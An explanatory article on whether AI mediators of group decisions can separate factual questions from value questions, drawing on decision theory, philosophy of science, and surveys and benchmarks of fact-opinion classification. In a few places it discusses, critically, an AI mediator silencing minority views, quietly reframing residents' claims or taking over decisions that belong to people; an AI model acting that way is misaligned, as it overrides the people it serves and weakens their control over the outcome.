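# Separating factual questions from value questions in AI-mediated group decisions

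## What does it mean to split a group decision into factual and value questions?

Town councils, companies and campaign groups increasingly use AI systems to help make group decisions. Members write down what they think, and the system, called an *AI mediator*, sends back summaries, draft statements, questions or proposals. PBS reported that nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky (about a tenth of the city) cast more than a million votes over 33 days on ideas such as more parks, affordable housing and public transit. Jigsaw, a technology unit of Google, then used AI to condense 3,940 ideas into a public report. The company's *Reimagining the Town Hall Meeting for the AI Age* describes the exercise as the largest town hall in United States history.

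When people comment on a group decision, some of what they write is about how things are, some is about what matters, and much of it is simply about what to do. Planners and decision theorists have proposed for decades that groups separate these, using evidence to answer the factual questions and letting the people affected answer the rest. An AI mediator can now do this automatically across thousands of comments, so whether it should is now a practical question.

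### Ten remarks about one street

Suppose a town council is deciding whether to close the main street to cars and asks residents to send their thoughts to an AI mediator. The mediator first sorts these under three headings.

A *factual question* is about how the world is or what an action would cause, and evidence could in principle settle it. Forecasts are factual questions, even though nobody can check them yet. A *value question* is about what matters, how much, and to whom it is owed. An *action choice* is a choice among things the group could do, and it depends on both facts and values. Debating textbooks have long made a similar distinction between propositions of fact, value and policy. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) used a language model to apply the textbook scheme to 2,262 posts on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and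 invite others to change their minds. The model classified 44.7% of the posts as value claims, 28.0% as factual claims and 27.3% as policy claims.

| | Remark | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Nine thousand cars a day use that street." | Factual claim. A traffic counter settles it. |
| 2 | "The traffic will just move to Mill Lane." | Factual claim about what closure would cause. |
| 3 | "Shops lose trade when customers can't park outside." | Factual claim. Other towns' records bear on it. |
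| 4 | "A child walking to school alone matters more than a quick drive to work." | Value statement about how much things matter. |
| 5 | "It's unfair to give Mill Lane the noise so the centre can have the quiet." | Value statement about who is owed what. |
| 6 | "A town centre ought to be somewhere you want to sit down." | Value statement about what matters. |
| 7 | "Close it from May to September." | Action choice. |
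| 8 | "Leave it open and build two more crossings." | Action choice. |
| 9 | "That street isn't safe." | Resists sorting. |
| 10 | "I've had the bakery for twenty years and this would finish me." | Resists sorting. |

Even the easy rows lean on one another. Remark 5 only has force if remark 2 is true.

Remark 9 resists because "safe" is a *thick term*, a word that describes and evaluates at once. Part of the remark is about collisions, which the police can count. The other part is about how many collisions are too many, and no count answers that. Chen and colleagues gave their model "Self-driving cars are safer than human drivers" as a textbook example of a factual claim, which seems right for a comparison of two crash rates. "That street isn't safe" makes no comparison, so somebody has to supply the acceptable rate. (Some philosophers doubt that anyone can take such words apart at all.)

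The baker's remark combines personal history, a forecast and an implied appeal. *Argument Mining with Structured SVMs and RNNs* (2017) introduced a collection of public comments on a proposed US debt collection rule, with a separate class, "testimony", for first-hand reports like this one. According to *Argument Mining using BERT and Self-Attention based Embeddings* (2023), the statements in the 731 comments were 45% value judgments, 21% testimony, 17% policy proposals, only 16% checkable facts, and 1% citations. A mediator with only three headings, and none for testimony, must either treat the remark as a forecast and ask for the baker's accounts, or treat it as a statement that livelihoods matter and lose the information in it.

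People also find this sorting hard. Two members of Chen and colleagues' team independently labelled 100 of the forum posts and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.45, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two language models that sorted all the posts agreed more, with a kappa of 0.75. This is only mildly reassuring, because two models can agree by making the same mistakes. The task was also easier than a mediator's, because each post received only one label, for its main claim.

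People also leave much of what they value unsaid, which makes the split harder. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) used several language models to reconstruct the premises behind 1,943 conclusions that guests on the Lex Fridman podcast drew about the effects of AI. In this analysis, the speakers left 42.5% of their value premises unspoken, against about 9% of their factual ones. The exact figures depend on how much the models read into the transcripts. Still, if residents write even roughly the way podcast guests talk, a mediator that sorts only what they write will make the disagreement over the street look more factual than it is.

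### Two ways to divide the issue

Once it has sorted the remarks, the town can organise the decision in two ways.

The *two-way split* separates factual claims from action choices. Somebody settles remarks 1 to 3, the residents receive the findings, and then they vote on whether to close the street. The procedure has no separate step for remarks 4 to 6. Each voter weighs them privately, and the ballot records only a yes or a no. A retired resident who wants quiet and a café owner who wants tables on the pavement both vote to close. If the council later has to choose between a closure with evening music and one without, it will know that a majority wanted the closure but not what they wanted from it. The Bowling Green votes have the same limitation, since a vote for more parks does not show whether the voter cares about shade, football or house prices.

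Under the *three-way split*, the town asks about facts, values and actions separately. Residents say how much weight they give to trade, to quiet, to the walk to school and to Mill Lane, and these answers become public in their own right. *Public participation in decision making* (Renn, Webler and colleagues, 1993) describes a similar procedure that planners had used many times in West Germany. Organised interest groups named the criteria, experts judged how each option would perform on them, and panels of randomly selected citizens weighed the results and recommended a policy. Renn and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure assumes people can draw up the criteria and judge the options against them as separate tasks.

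They also deliberately kept the interest groups from setting the weights, because they expected each group to choose weights that favoured the option it already wanted. Asking for values openly gives people a reason to misstate them. A resident who wants the street closed can claim to care only about children's safety, but would gain nothing by exaggerating in a plain yes-or-no vote.

### The arithmetic behind the split

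The idea that facts and values are separable inputs comes from decision theory. As Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, summarise the standard account, a rational person sets beliefs and values independently of each other, and then picks the action with the highest expected utility:

$$\text{choose the action } a \text{ with the highest } \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o)$$

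Here *o* stands for each possible outcome. The factual part is *P(o | a)*, the probability of an outcome if the group takes action *a*. The value part is *U(o)*, a number for how good that outcome would be. For each action, the group multiplies the probability of each outcome by its value and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the largest total.

Suppose closing the street will either make it lively, which every resident scores at 100, or empty it, which every resident scores at 0. Keeping it open is certain to leave things as they are.

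| Resident | P(lively, if closed) | U(street as now) | Total for closing | Total for keeping open | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.7 | 60 | 70 | 60 | Close |
| Pharmacist | 0.5 | 60 | 50 | 60 | Keep open |
| Carer | 0.7 | 80 | 70 | 80 | Keep open |

The teacher's total for closing the street is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 0 = 70, which beats the 60 for today's street. The pharmacist has the same values but is more pessimistic about trade, so only *P* changes, and the total for closing drops to 50. The carer shares the teacher's forecast but drives a disabled parent to the door of the surgery every week, so only *U* changes. Today's street is worth 80 to the carer, so closing loses again.

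The pharmacist and the carer would cast identical votes, but different things would change their minds. If a summer trial persuades everybody that the chance of a lively street is 0.75, the pharmacist switches sides (75 against 60) and the carer does not (75 against 80). A permit for disabled passengers might win over the carer but would not change the pharmacist's vote. Evidence could also change the carer's vote if it raised the probability above 0.8, so a person's values also determine how high the probability must be before they switch.

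The same arithmetic shows that a vote between two options reveals little about voters' values. If the town has settled on a probability of 0.7 and every voter accepts it, a vote to close the street shows only that the voter scores the present street below 70, which could mean 69 or 5.

Real disputes can also be divided into factual and value questions, at least on paper. Koçak and colleagues compared what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio had said about AI and employment. Both expected AI to eliminate jobs. They disagreed on two causal questions: whether the gains would go mostly to a few people, and whether displaced workers would adjust without new policy. They also disagreed on two value questions: whether the transition was desirable given the strain on social stability, and whether a change that was good on average still called for urgent action.

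The formula describes one person, but the residents of a town can agree on a decision for opposite reasons. One resident may vote for closure because she expects crowds and wants them, while a neighbour votes for it because he expects an empty street and wants that. Economists call this *spurious unanimity*, and *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes it as a double disagreement, in beliefs and in tastes, that cancels out into superficial consensus. Hylland and Zeckhauser proved a related limit on separating beliefs from values. If a group pools its members' beliefs separately from their values, respects any belief they all share, and never picks an option when every member prefers another, then the group's beliefs can only be those of a single member.

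### Four places for a mediator to act

An AI mediator can take part in any of four steps: sorting the claims, settling the facts, eliciting the values, and recombining facts and values into a decision. Each step needs an *adjudicator*, meaning the person, crowd, market or AI system whose answer the group treats as settled. Different steps can have different adjudicators, and the mediator need not be one of them.

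The language model itself could sort the factual questions from the value questions, or the town could leave this to a human facilitator who checks the model's work, or to the resident who wrote the remark and can say what "safe" meant. To settle the facts, the town could ask traffic engineers, or rely on a crowd of residents who write and rate corrections, as users of X do in Community Notes. It could also open a betting market on next year's shop takings, or ask the AI. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) think an AI "expert on tap" is increasingly feasible. However, the best-known mediator, Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, was designed to combine people's opinions without evaluating their substance.

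Eliciting values differs from answering factual questions because an engineer can be right about traffic in a way that nobody can be right about how much the carer ought to mind. Somebody must still decide whose answers count and how to add them up, whether the answers come from a survey, a panel of randomly selected citizens, or an AI that interviews each resident. The values and the factual answers can then be recombined by the voters, by the council, or through a calculation like the one above. In futarchy, a proposal by the economist Robin Hanson, voters would choose the goal and betting markets would pick the policy. A two-way split omits the third step and leaves each voter to perform the fourth alone.

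### Why people want the split, and why others distrust it

One reason to separate the questions is to stop wasting expertise. Hammond (1980), a psychologist of judgment, complained that public debate confuses fact with value so often that it squanders and discredits technical knowledge "in fruitless and bitter dispute". If the town first agrees on what the traffic counter recorded, the engineer no longer has to defend that number against people whose anger is really about Mill Lane.

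Hanson goes further in *Beware Value Talk*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He argues that people mostly know roughly what they want, that facts usually matter far more to a decision, and that talk about values largely serves to display loyalties. A reader of the blog objected that "what we want" means something different in politics, where it includes what is good for other people, and that nobody discovers this by trying things out and seeing how they feel. Evidence on podcast guests suggests that the share of disagreement that comes from values varies with the topic. Koçak and colleagues traced about two-thirds of the root disagreements about whether AI threatens human survival to forecasts and causes, and only 11% to values. In the debate about AI companions, values accounted for a third of all the disagreements they found, though that sample was small.

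The companion debate also shows that people on opposite sides often argue for compatible conclusions. Of 1,030 pairings of an optimistic argument with a pessimistic one, only about a quarter were pairs where one person could not hold both conclusions. A mediator that pointed this out might shorten a town's debate, but nobody has shown that from these data, since the speakers never met.

Separating the two kinds of question also protects equality. An engineer's opinion about traffic flow deserves more weight than a baker's, but it is much harder to see why an engineer's opinion about how much quiet matters should. The town can then defer to engineers on traffic without giving them extra votes on quiet. Accordingly, Renn and colleagues' citizens served as "value consultants".

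The distrust starts because somebody has to decide which questions are factual and which are about values. Suppose a mother says "That street isn't safe", meaning that she won't let her eight-year-old cross there. If the mediator treats her remark as a factual claim, it finds two minor injuries in five years of records and corrects her by reporting that the street is safe. If it treats the remark as a value judgment, nobody checks the records. Either way, the mediator's choice changes the argument, and she had no say in it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge this danger, warning that an AI that tries to improve a discussion could end up "cooking the books" by silencing minority views or taking over decisions that belong to people.

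Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue more broadly that every method of representing what a group wants, from opinion polls to language models, rests on design choices that its makers rarely spell out. They would therefore let groups use such tools to explore their own views but never to bind themselves. *Democracy's Compression Problem*, on the blog Reboot Democracy, makes a similar point about summarising, which determines what an institution sees and what is left out. *When AI Optimises Democracy Loses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns against systems that take a goal as given and compute the best route to it, which it calls "technocracy with a confidence interval". It recommends instead an AI that lays out the trade-offs between values, which is closer to the three-way split than to having no split.

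The worked example above contains a choice of this kind. Its two outcomes were a lively street and an empty one. Neither included Mill Lane, so the noise there did not affect anyone's total, and no resident had voted to leave it out.

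## Can factual questions be separated from value questions?

Whoever left Mill Lane out of that arithmetic made a value judgment, even though the result looked like a calculation. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about whether anyone can keep such judgments out of factual findings. The dispute matters in practice for an AI mediator, because sorting remarks into facts and values presupposes that each remark, or at least each part of one, is only one or the other.

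### Hume's gap and Weber's rule

Discussions of this question usually start with David Hume's complaint, in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), that moral writers move from how things are to how they ought to be without explaining the step. In the street debate, a resident might argue, "Two people got hurt there, so we should close it." Police records can confirm the injuries, but the conclusion doesn't follow without a premise such as "two injuries in five years are too many to accept for the sake of through traffic". A neighbour who rejects that premise can accept the records and still vote to keep the street open.

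Hume's point is about arguments, so a mediator can apply it by listing the factual premises a resident has offered, checking whether the conclusion follows from those alone, and asking for the missing value premise if it doesn't. The mediator would have to ask often if residents leave as many of their values unspoken as the podcast guests described earlier did.

The German sociologist Max Weber turned the distinction into a rule for experts. In the lecture *Science as a Vocation* (1917), Weber argued that scholars can tell people how to reach a goal, what side effects to expect and whether two of their goals conflict, but cannot, as scholars, tell them which goal to choose. A traffic engineer can therefore tell the town that a car-free centre and a quiet Mill Lane are incompatible, if the traffic models support this. That is a factual finding, and useful to residents who had hoped for both,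 but the engineer has no special standing to say which one they should give up.

Weber accepted that values influence which questions researchers find worth studying. The modern ideal of value-free science, as the philosopher Heather Douglas explains in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, also lets moral and political values guide the choice of projects and the ethical limits on experiments. Once the research is under way, only "epistemic" values, which help scientists choose between theories, are supposed to count. Critics question both whether scientists can achieve this ideal and whether they should want to, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity*.

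### Can anyone take "unsafe" apart?

In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), the philosopher Hilary Putnam accepted that separating facts from values is sometimes useful, but denied that every statement is either factual or evaluative. His main evidence was thick terms, which describe and evaluate at the same time. When a historian writes that a king was exceptionally cruel and that his cruelty provoked a revolt, the word "cruel" helps to explain the revolt and also condemns the king. Putnam called this "entanglement."

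People who favour a clean split between facts and values reply that a thick term is a description with an evaluation attached, and that people can separate the two, as the earlier example separated the number of collisions from how many are too many. This approach largely works for "unsafe".

Putnam, drawing on the philosophers Iris Murdoch and John McDowell, answered that nobody can find the descriptive part of a word like "unsafe" without using the evaluative part. Suppose an engineer with no interest in people's fears had to learn which places residents call unsafe from examples such as a road with fast lorries, an unlit alley where a man followed somebody home, and a pavement that ices over in January. These places have little in common physically. Residents group them together because each threatens something they care about, and the engineer would need to understand that concern to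 predict what they'd say about a new place. The mother who won't let her eight-year-old cross the main street may be reacting to a blind corner. If the mediator translates "unsafe" as "recorded injuries per year", it replaces her claim with a different one that is easier to check.

How much this matters depends on the claim.

| Claim | What evidence can settle | What evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
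| "Nine thousand cars a day use that street." | The count | Very little, perhaps whether vans are cars |
| "That street isn't safe." | Speeds, collisions, near misses, how many children cross alone | Which dangers count, and how much danger is too much |
| "It's unfair to give Mill Lane the noise." | How much noise would move, and who lives there | Whether moving it wrongs them |
| "It's cruel to make disabled visitors walk from the car park." | The distance, and how many people it would hurt | Whether the hardship is needless, and whether the council deserves blame for it |

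The entanglement of facts and values is a good reason not to label a whole sentence as one or the other, but a much weaker reason to stop checking the facts in it. The mother would presumably want to know if the police had failed to log half the collisions at that corner, and people can find that out without agreeing on what "unsafe" means.

Putnam also thought that people can reason well or badly about values. If that's right, a mediator should ask for the reasons behind "It's unfair to Mill Lane", as it would for a forecast, rather than treat the claim as a preference and count how many people share it.

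### How sure is sure enough?

Values also affect whether we accept claims that contain no thick terms. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that accepting or rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Since evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, the scientist must decide when it is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim *inductive risk*.

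A short calculation makes the argument exact. Let *p* be the probability that the claim "Somebody will get hurt on that street in the next two years unless we close it" is true. Let *c₁* be how much worse it is to wrongly accept the claim (the town closes the street for nothing) than to make the right decision, and let *c₂* be how much worse it is to wrongly reject it (the street stays open and somebody gets hurt).

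If the town acts on the claim, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*)*c₁*. If the town ignores the claim, the expected cost is *p* *c₂*. Acting is better when

$$(1-p)\,c_1 < p\,c_2$$

Adding *p* *c₁* to both sides gives *c₁* < *p*(*c₁* + *c₂*), and therefore

$$p > \frac{c_1}{c_1+c_2}$$

Suppose a parent rates the harm of a needless closure at 1 and of a preventable injury at 4. The parent's threshold is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2, so by the parent's values the town should close the street if the claim's probability is above 0.2, even if the claim is probably false. The baker expects a closure to put the bakery out of business and thinks most injuries there would be sprained wrists. If the baker therefore rates a needless closure at 4 and a preventable injury at 1, the baker's threshold is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

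If the evidence puts the probability at 0.5, the parent will say that the danger is obvious and the baker will say that nobody has proved it. They agree about the evidence, even though they sound as if they don't. A mediator that sent them more traffic data would not resolve their disagreement unless the data moved the probability below 0.2 or above 0.8.

The carer in the earlier example was using the same rule. They would switch only if the probability of a lively street rose above 0.8, because closing the street wrongly would lose 80 points and keeping it open wrongly would lose 20.

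Institutions set their thresholds this way. Douglas points out that emergency rooms accept many false alarms because they try hard not to miss a heart attack. Courts instead let some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones.

One way to keep a researcher's personal values out is to use the same threshold for everything. But a fixed threshold has a ratio of costs built into it. By the formula, anyone who refuses to act on a claim until it is 95% certain treats wrongly accepting it as 19 times worse than wrongly rejecting it. That might suit a physics journal. It seems an odd default for a school crossing. (Statisticians' 5% significance level is not quite the same thing, since it limits how often researchers find an effect when there isn't one.)

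### Could experts report only the probabilities?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He argued that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to whoever has to act. Different people will use the same finding for different purposes, with different consequences if it is wrong, so no single threshold for accepting it could suit them all. For example, a forecast of footfall on the main street might matter to the council, a bus company and somebody about to sign a lease.

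Rudner had already considered this reply. He argued that a scientist must accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.7 before reporting it, and must therefore decide that the evidence for that hypothesis is strong enough. This answer seems a bit hasty, because a forecaster can be 70% confident without separately deciding whether to accept the 70% figure.

Douglas, who first made the case at length in a 2000 paper, gives a more practical answer that is harder to rebut. Researchers make choices that affect the result long before they compute any probability. In a 1978 study, researchers gave rats one of three doses of dioxin, a toxic chemical, and kept a control group. After two years they examined slides of the rats' livers for tumours. Over the next fourteen years, three groups re-examined the slides and came to different conclusions about the cancer rates. The examiners had to decide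 how to label each ambiguous slide. Labelling too many as cancer would make dioxin look more dangerous and lead to needless regulation, while labelling too few would lead to weak regulation. An industry-sponsored re-reading in the 1990s helped to weaken water-quality standards in Maine.

In principle, the researchers could include their uncertainty about each slide in the final probability. Douglas replies that they often don't know how large that uncertainty is. For example, epidemiologists rely on death certificates, which are unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rates well.

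The same problem arises in the street example. To estimate the chance of an injury, someone must first decide whether a grazed knee counts, whether to include a cyclist who fell without touching a car, and what to do about unreported collisions. An analyst can sometimes deal with such a choice by calculating the chance both ways. If the chance is 0.5 with those cyclists included and 0.3 without them, the parent wants to close the street in both cases and the baker wants it open in both, so including the cyclists doesn't change what either of them wants. This works well for two or three such choices, but few readers could follow the results for fifty.

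None of this refutes Hume. Douglas agrees that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is", and that evidence and values are different things. She claims that both go into deciding whether a description is accurate enough to use.

Jeffrey's advice is also still a good habit, even if it can't make findings value-free. When a mediator reports "about a 50% chance of an injury in two years" instead of "the street is safe," it leaves the biggest value choice, the threshold for calling the street safe, to the residents.

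### Six more ways in

Values can also affect a factual finding through how someone sets up the question. The findings below use invented numbers, and all of them could be true at once.

| Choice | Example |
|---|---|
| Which question to ask | "Would closure reduce injuries on the main street?" ignores Mill Lane. "Would closure reduce injuries in the town?" includes it. |
| Which outcomes to measure | The street has few injuries, partly because parents no longer let children near it. A count of children walking alone would make it look worse. |
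| The baseline | Closure prevents four injuries compared with the street as it is, but only one compared with adding two crossings. |
| The time horizon | Shop takings fall for three months after closure and are higher after three years. |
| Averages or distribution | Takings across forty shops of equal size rise by 4% on average. Thirty shops gain 10% and ten lose 14%. |
| The burden of proof | A summer trial gives no clear result. The street stays open if supporters had to prove a benefit, and closes if opponents had to prove harm. |

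The sociologist Allan Mazur thought that only blatant value statements need to be removed from a factual dispute. None of these six choices looks blatant. Yet an analyst could truthfully report the 4% average, and the baker, whose shop is one of the ten, would still have a fair complaint.

Choosing what to measure is especially influential, because people tend to forget what nobody measured. In futarchy, choosing a welfare measure is a formal step. In most studies, an analyst chooses what to measure as an incidental part of other work.

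In *Science and Values in the Regulatory Process*, Ashford (1988) treats the burden of proof as mainly a question of how much evidence should trigger a requirement to act. Ashford counts warning people about a hazard and compensating them for harm as forms of regulation, along with controlling the hazard itself. The amount of evidence required need not be the same for each. For example, a town could reasonably put up a warning sign on evidence that would not justify closing the street.

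Weber would probably not have found most of this list alarming. Once somebody has fixed the question, the measure and the baseline, the answer, such as whether takings rose by 4% on average, doesn't depend on anyone's values. The problem is that residents usually see the finding with no indication that someone else made these choices.

### How well do people sort claims?

Even if factual and value questions can be partly separated in principle, someone has to sort them. The best-known test of whether ordinary people can do this is a Pew Research Center survey, *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News*. Mitchell, Gottfried and colleagues (2018) showed 5,035 American adults five factual statements, five opinions and two borderline statements. They told participants to classify a statement as factual if evidence could prove or disprove it, whether or not they thought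 it was accurate.

Only 26% of people classified all five factual statements correctly, and 35% classified all five opinions correctly. About seven in ten got at least three of the factual statements right, but random guessing would achieve that half the time. Some factual statements were much harder to classify than others. 77% recognised "President Barack Obama was born in the United States" as factual, but only 54% recognised the statement that immigrants in the country illegally have some constitutional rights as factual.

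People in both parties tended to call a statement factual when it suited their side. The statement that Obama was born in the United States was called factual by 89% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans. The claim that a $15 minimum wage is "essential" to the economy is an opinion, but 37% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans called it factual. When people wrongly called a factual statement an opinion, they mostly disagreed with it, so calling a statement an opinion seems to be, at least sometimes, a way of rejecting it.

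One of Pew's borderline statements was a prediction that extra scrutiny of Muslim Americans would not reduce terrorism. Pew treated it as partly opinion because nobody yet knew the result, and 74% of people called it an opinion. Under the definition used here, however, a forecast is a factual question. This matters to a mediator because, if residents view forecasts as Pew did, many of them will regard "The traffic will just move to Mill Lane" as an opinion they are free to ignore.

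A follow-up was less flattering. Mettler and Mondak (2024), in *Fact-opinion differentiation*, gave twelve statements, including Pew's ten, to 2,500 Americans in a 2019 survey. The average score was 59.9%, and 45.7% of people did no better than chance. Only 26% recognised "The Earth is between 5,000 and 10,000 years old" as a statement of fact. (It is a false one, and Mettler and Mondak suspect that many people thought something like "they're wrong, but they're entitled to their opinion".)

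Mettler and Mondak also tried to separate partisan mistakes from other mistakes. They measured accuracy as improvement over guessing, so somebody with nine right and three wrong scores (9 − 3)/12, or 0.5. They measured partisan error by how far a person's answers favoured their own party. On average, accuracy made up 26.9% of the total, partisan error 28.5% and other error 44.6%. These are shares of an index, so they do not mean that 28.5% of answers were partisan mistakes. Chance alone would produce some apparent partisanship, but the observed level was more than double that. Most discouragingly, people with more education and political knowledge made fewer of the other errors but about as many partisan ones.

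Some partisan answers may be insincere. In *Less Partisan but No More Competent*, Graham and Yair ran four survey experiments with 10,614 people in the United States and Israel. Before classifying a statement as fact or opinion, some people could say whether they agreed with it or thought it accurate, which gave them another way to express their loyalties. Graham and Yair estimate that insincere answers inflate the gap between political camps by about 50–60% in the United States and 30% in Israel. But accuracy did not improve, because while some people had knowingly been giving wrong answers, others had been right only because the correct answer suited their side.

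A mediator that asks residents to sort their own remarks into factual and value claims could first ask whether they agree. This is unlikely to make the sorting much more accurate.

### Do language models do better?

Two tasks in computer science resemble separating factual questions from value questions. *Subjectivity detection* means deciding whether a sentence expresses the writer's own viewpoint, and *check-worthiness detection* means finding claims that deserve a fact-check.

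Ruggeri, Muti and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the CLEF-2025 CheckThat! Lab Task 1 on Subjectivity*, report on a competition in which more than twenty teams classified sentences from news articles in nine languages as subjective or objective. The organisers scored the systems by F1, which rewards finding the sentences of each type and avoiding false alarms, and has a maximum of 1. The best systems reached 0.81 in English and 0.85 in German, but only 0.51 in Greek.

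The human labels were not very reliable either. On the new English test sentences, which came from articles on controversial topics, the annotators' agreement was only 0.43 on a scale similar to kappa. In Romanian, agreement was 0.30, yet the best system scored 0.81, so low human agreement does not by itself explain poor machine scores. But it makes a high score harder to interpret, because the system may have learned how one group of annotators settles close calls.

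Instructions made a large difference to how well models labelled sentences as subjective or objective. In *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025*, Elbouanani, Dufraisse and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label English sentences without further guidance. It scored 0.54 and called far too many sentences subjective. Adding the annotation guidelines raised the score to 0.66, and adding six examples raised it to 0.76. Having two models argue the case before a third acting as judge gave 0.77, barely more than the examples did.

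Much better models are available now, so these scores are a poor guide to what a mediator could achieve in late 2026. Better models do not fix bad labels, though. When Elbouanani and colleagues looked into their weak results on the Arabic data, they found labels that contradicted the dataset's guidelines. An emotional appeal referring to "the enemy" was labeled "objective", while an announcement of a World Cup broadcast was labeled "subjective". On an earlier Arabic dataset, the same approach scored 0.84.

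The guidelines also don't classify statements the way a town needs. In the version Elbouanani and colleagues gave their models, predictions are subjective, and a statement of feeling that nobody can fact-check may be objective. A mediator built on such a classifier would treat the Mill Lane forecast as an opinion, as most of Pew's respondents probably would, and nobody would check it.

Check-worthiness is partly a value judgment by definition, since a claim must be important enough to the public to deserve checking. In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) used twelve open-weight models to sort claims from a white supremacist forum into check-worthy facts, unimportant facts and non-factual statements. The best model agreed with a human expert on about 59% of the claims, a kappa of 0.37, and larger models did no better than smaller ones. When Ocampo and colleagues merged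 the last two categories, leaving only the choice of whether a claim was worth checking, the kappa rose to 0.48. They compare this with the agreement between human annotators on a similar task.

This kind of disagreement is more common for some claims than others. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), annotators tended to agree on claims that were clearly verifiable or clearly vague. According to *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026), much human disagreement occurs in ambiguous or socially sensitive cases, and older datasets hid it by keeping only the majority's label. Remarks about a contested street are likely to include many ambiguous or sensitive cases.

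Models can help find the hard cases, even when they cannot settle them. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), researchers had three models from different companies label 825 utterances that experts had already labelled. The more the models disagreed, the less accurate their majority answer was. Using models from different companies mattered, because asking one model to imitate several experts produced little variety.

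### What a partial separation needs

A town could get most of the benefits of separating factual questions from value questions without believing that they separate cleanly. First, the mediator should divide remarks into parts instead of giving each remark a single label. Some evidence suggests that this helps. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared 21 AI judges on pairs of answers chosen because the judges disagreed about which was better. The judges agreed only 49.8% of the time on which answer was better overall, but 84.3% of the time on separate attributes of the answers. Seven human raters showed the same pattern, though on only 21 cases, with 57.6% agreement overall and 92.8% on the attributes.

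However, when the AI judges picked different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time, compared with 91.5% for harmfulness. Dividing a dispute into parts shows where people disagree, and that disagreement may be about the facts.

The mediator also needs a policy for remarks it cannot confidently classify as factual claims or value judgments, and the threshold formula applies here too. As with the mother's remark, mistaking a value judgment for a factual claim produces a needless correction, while the opposite mistake leaves a claim unchecked. AI systems already write fact-checking notes on posts that make no factual claim. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a tool that lets users control this trade-off with a slider that changes how readily the tool marks a sentence as subjective.

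A mediator can also ask the person who wrote the remark what they meant. Suppose either mistake causes a loss of 4 and asking causes a loss of 1. If *p* is the probability that the remark is factual, treating it as factual has an expected loss of 4(1 − *p*), and treating it as a value has an expected loss of 4*p*. Both are above 1 when *p* is between 0.25 and 0.75, so the mediator should ask in that range.

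The mother who wrote "That street isn't safe" might then be told that the police recorded two minor injuries in five years and that their records leave out near misses. She might also be asked what would have to change before she let her child cross. If she says "the blind corner", the engineer has something to measure. If she says that no child should have to cross a through road, more measurements won't resolve her objection, and the town should treat it as a claim about what it owes to children.

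The residents, or a panel of them, should settle the six choices in the table before anyone collects data, because afterwards everybody will know which baseline favours which side. They should also say how bad each kind of mistake would be, so that the council doesn't have to guess whether the town is closer to the parent's 0.2 or the baker's 0.8.

At two minutes each, a facilitator would need about 130 hours to sort Bowling Green's 3,940 ideas. If several models sorted them first and disagreed on a fifth, checking only those would take about 26 hours. The facilitator should also check a random sample of the ideas the models agreed on, in case they all made the same mistake.

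## What happened when institutions tried the split before AI?

In the mid-1970s, hundreds of scientists opposed nuclear power in one New York Times advertisement, and hundreds supported it in another. Mazur (1993) recalls in *The Science Court* that technical experts then seemed about as reliable as psychiatric witnesses in court. Mazur, the sociologist mentioned earlier who wanted to remove only blatant value statements from factual disputes, joined a campaign to have scientists settle the facts in public before politicians decided what to do.

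### A court that would rule only on facts

In 1967, the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution for separating factual questions from value questions, which a journalist later nicknamed the "science court". Kantrowitz was concerned with "mixed decisions", which depend partly on new science and partly on politics or morals. Governments often have to make these decisions before scientists agree. Jurs explains in *Science Court* (2010) that Kantrowitz distrusted the usual advisory committees because their members often had preconceived ideas and little public accountability.

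In 1976 the administration of President Gerald Ford set up a task force on the idea, with Kantrowitz as chair and Mazur as a member. It planned a procedure that would work roughly like this:

1. Groups with a stake in the dispute apply to argue a side, and the organisers choose among them much as a government agency chooses contractors.
2. Each side lists its factual claims. A referee finds out which ones the other side accepts and tries to resolve differences over wording.
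3. The advocates argue about the remaining claims in public, in front of a panel of scientists, and cross-examine each other.
4. The panel publishes a report on what both sides accept, what it concludes about the disputed claims, and where the evidence is too weak for a conclusion. It can also suggest research.

The judges would be established scientists from neighbouring fields. *Pursuing Transparency Through Science Courts* (Field, 2000) quotes the task force's rule against judges who worked on the disputed topic or were already biased. In a dispute about whether low doses of radiation cause cancer, the panel might include a chemist and a statistician but no radiation biologist.

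Under this two-way split, the panel would judge the factual claims and elected officials would choose the action. In Mazur's example, the judges could say whether a certain amount of radiation might cause a certain number of cancers, but they had no special standing to say how many cancers a society should accept in exchange for electricity. The plan had no separate step for asking the public that question. The task force was also fairly modest about the facts, writing that it had "no illusions that this procedure will arrive at the truth".

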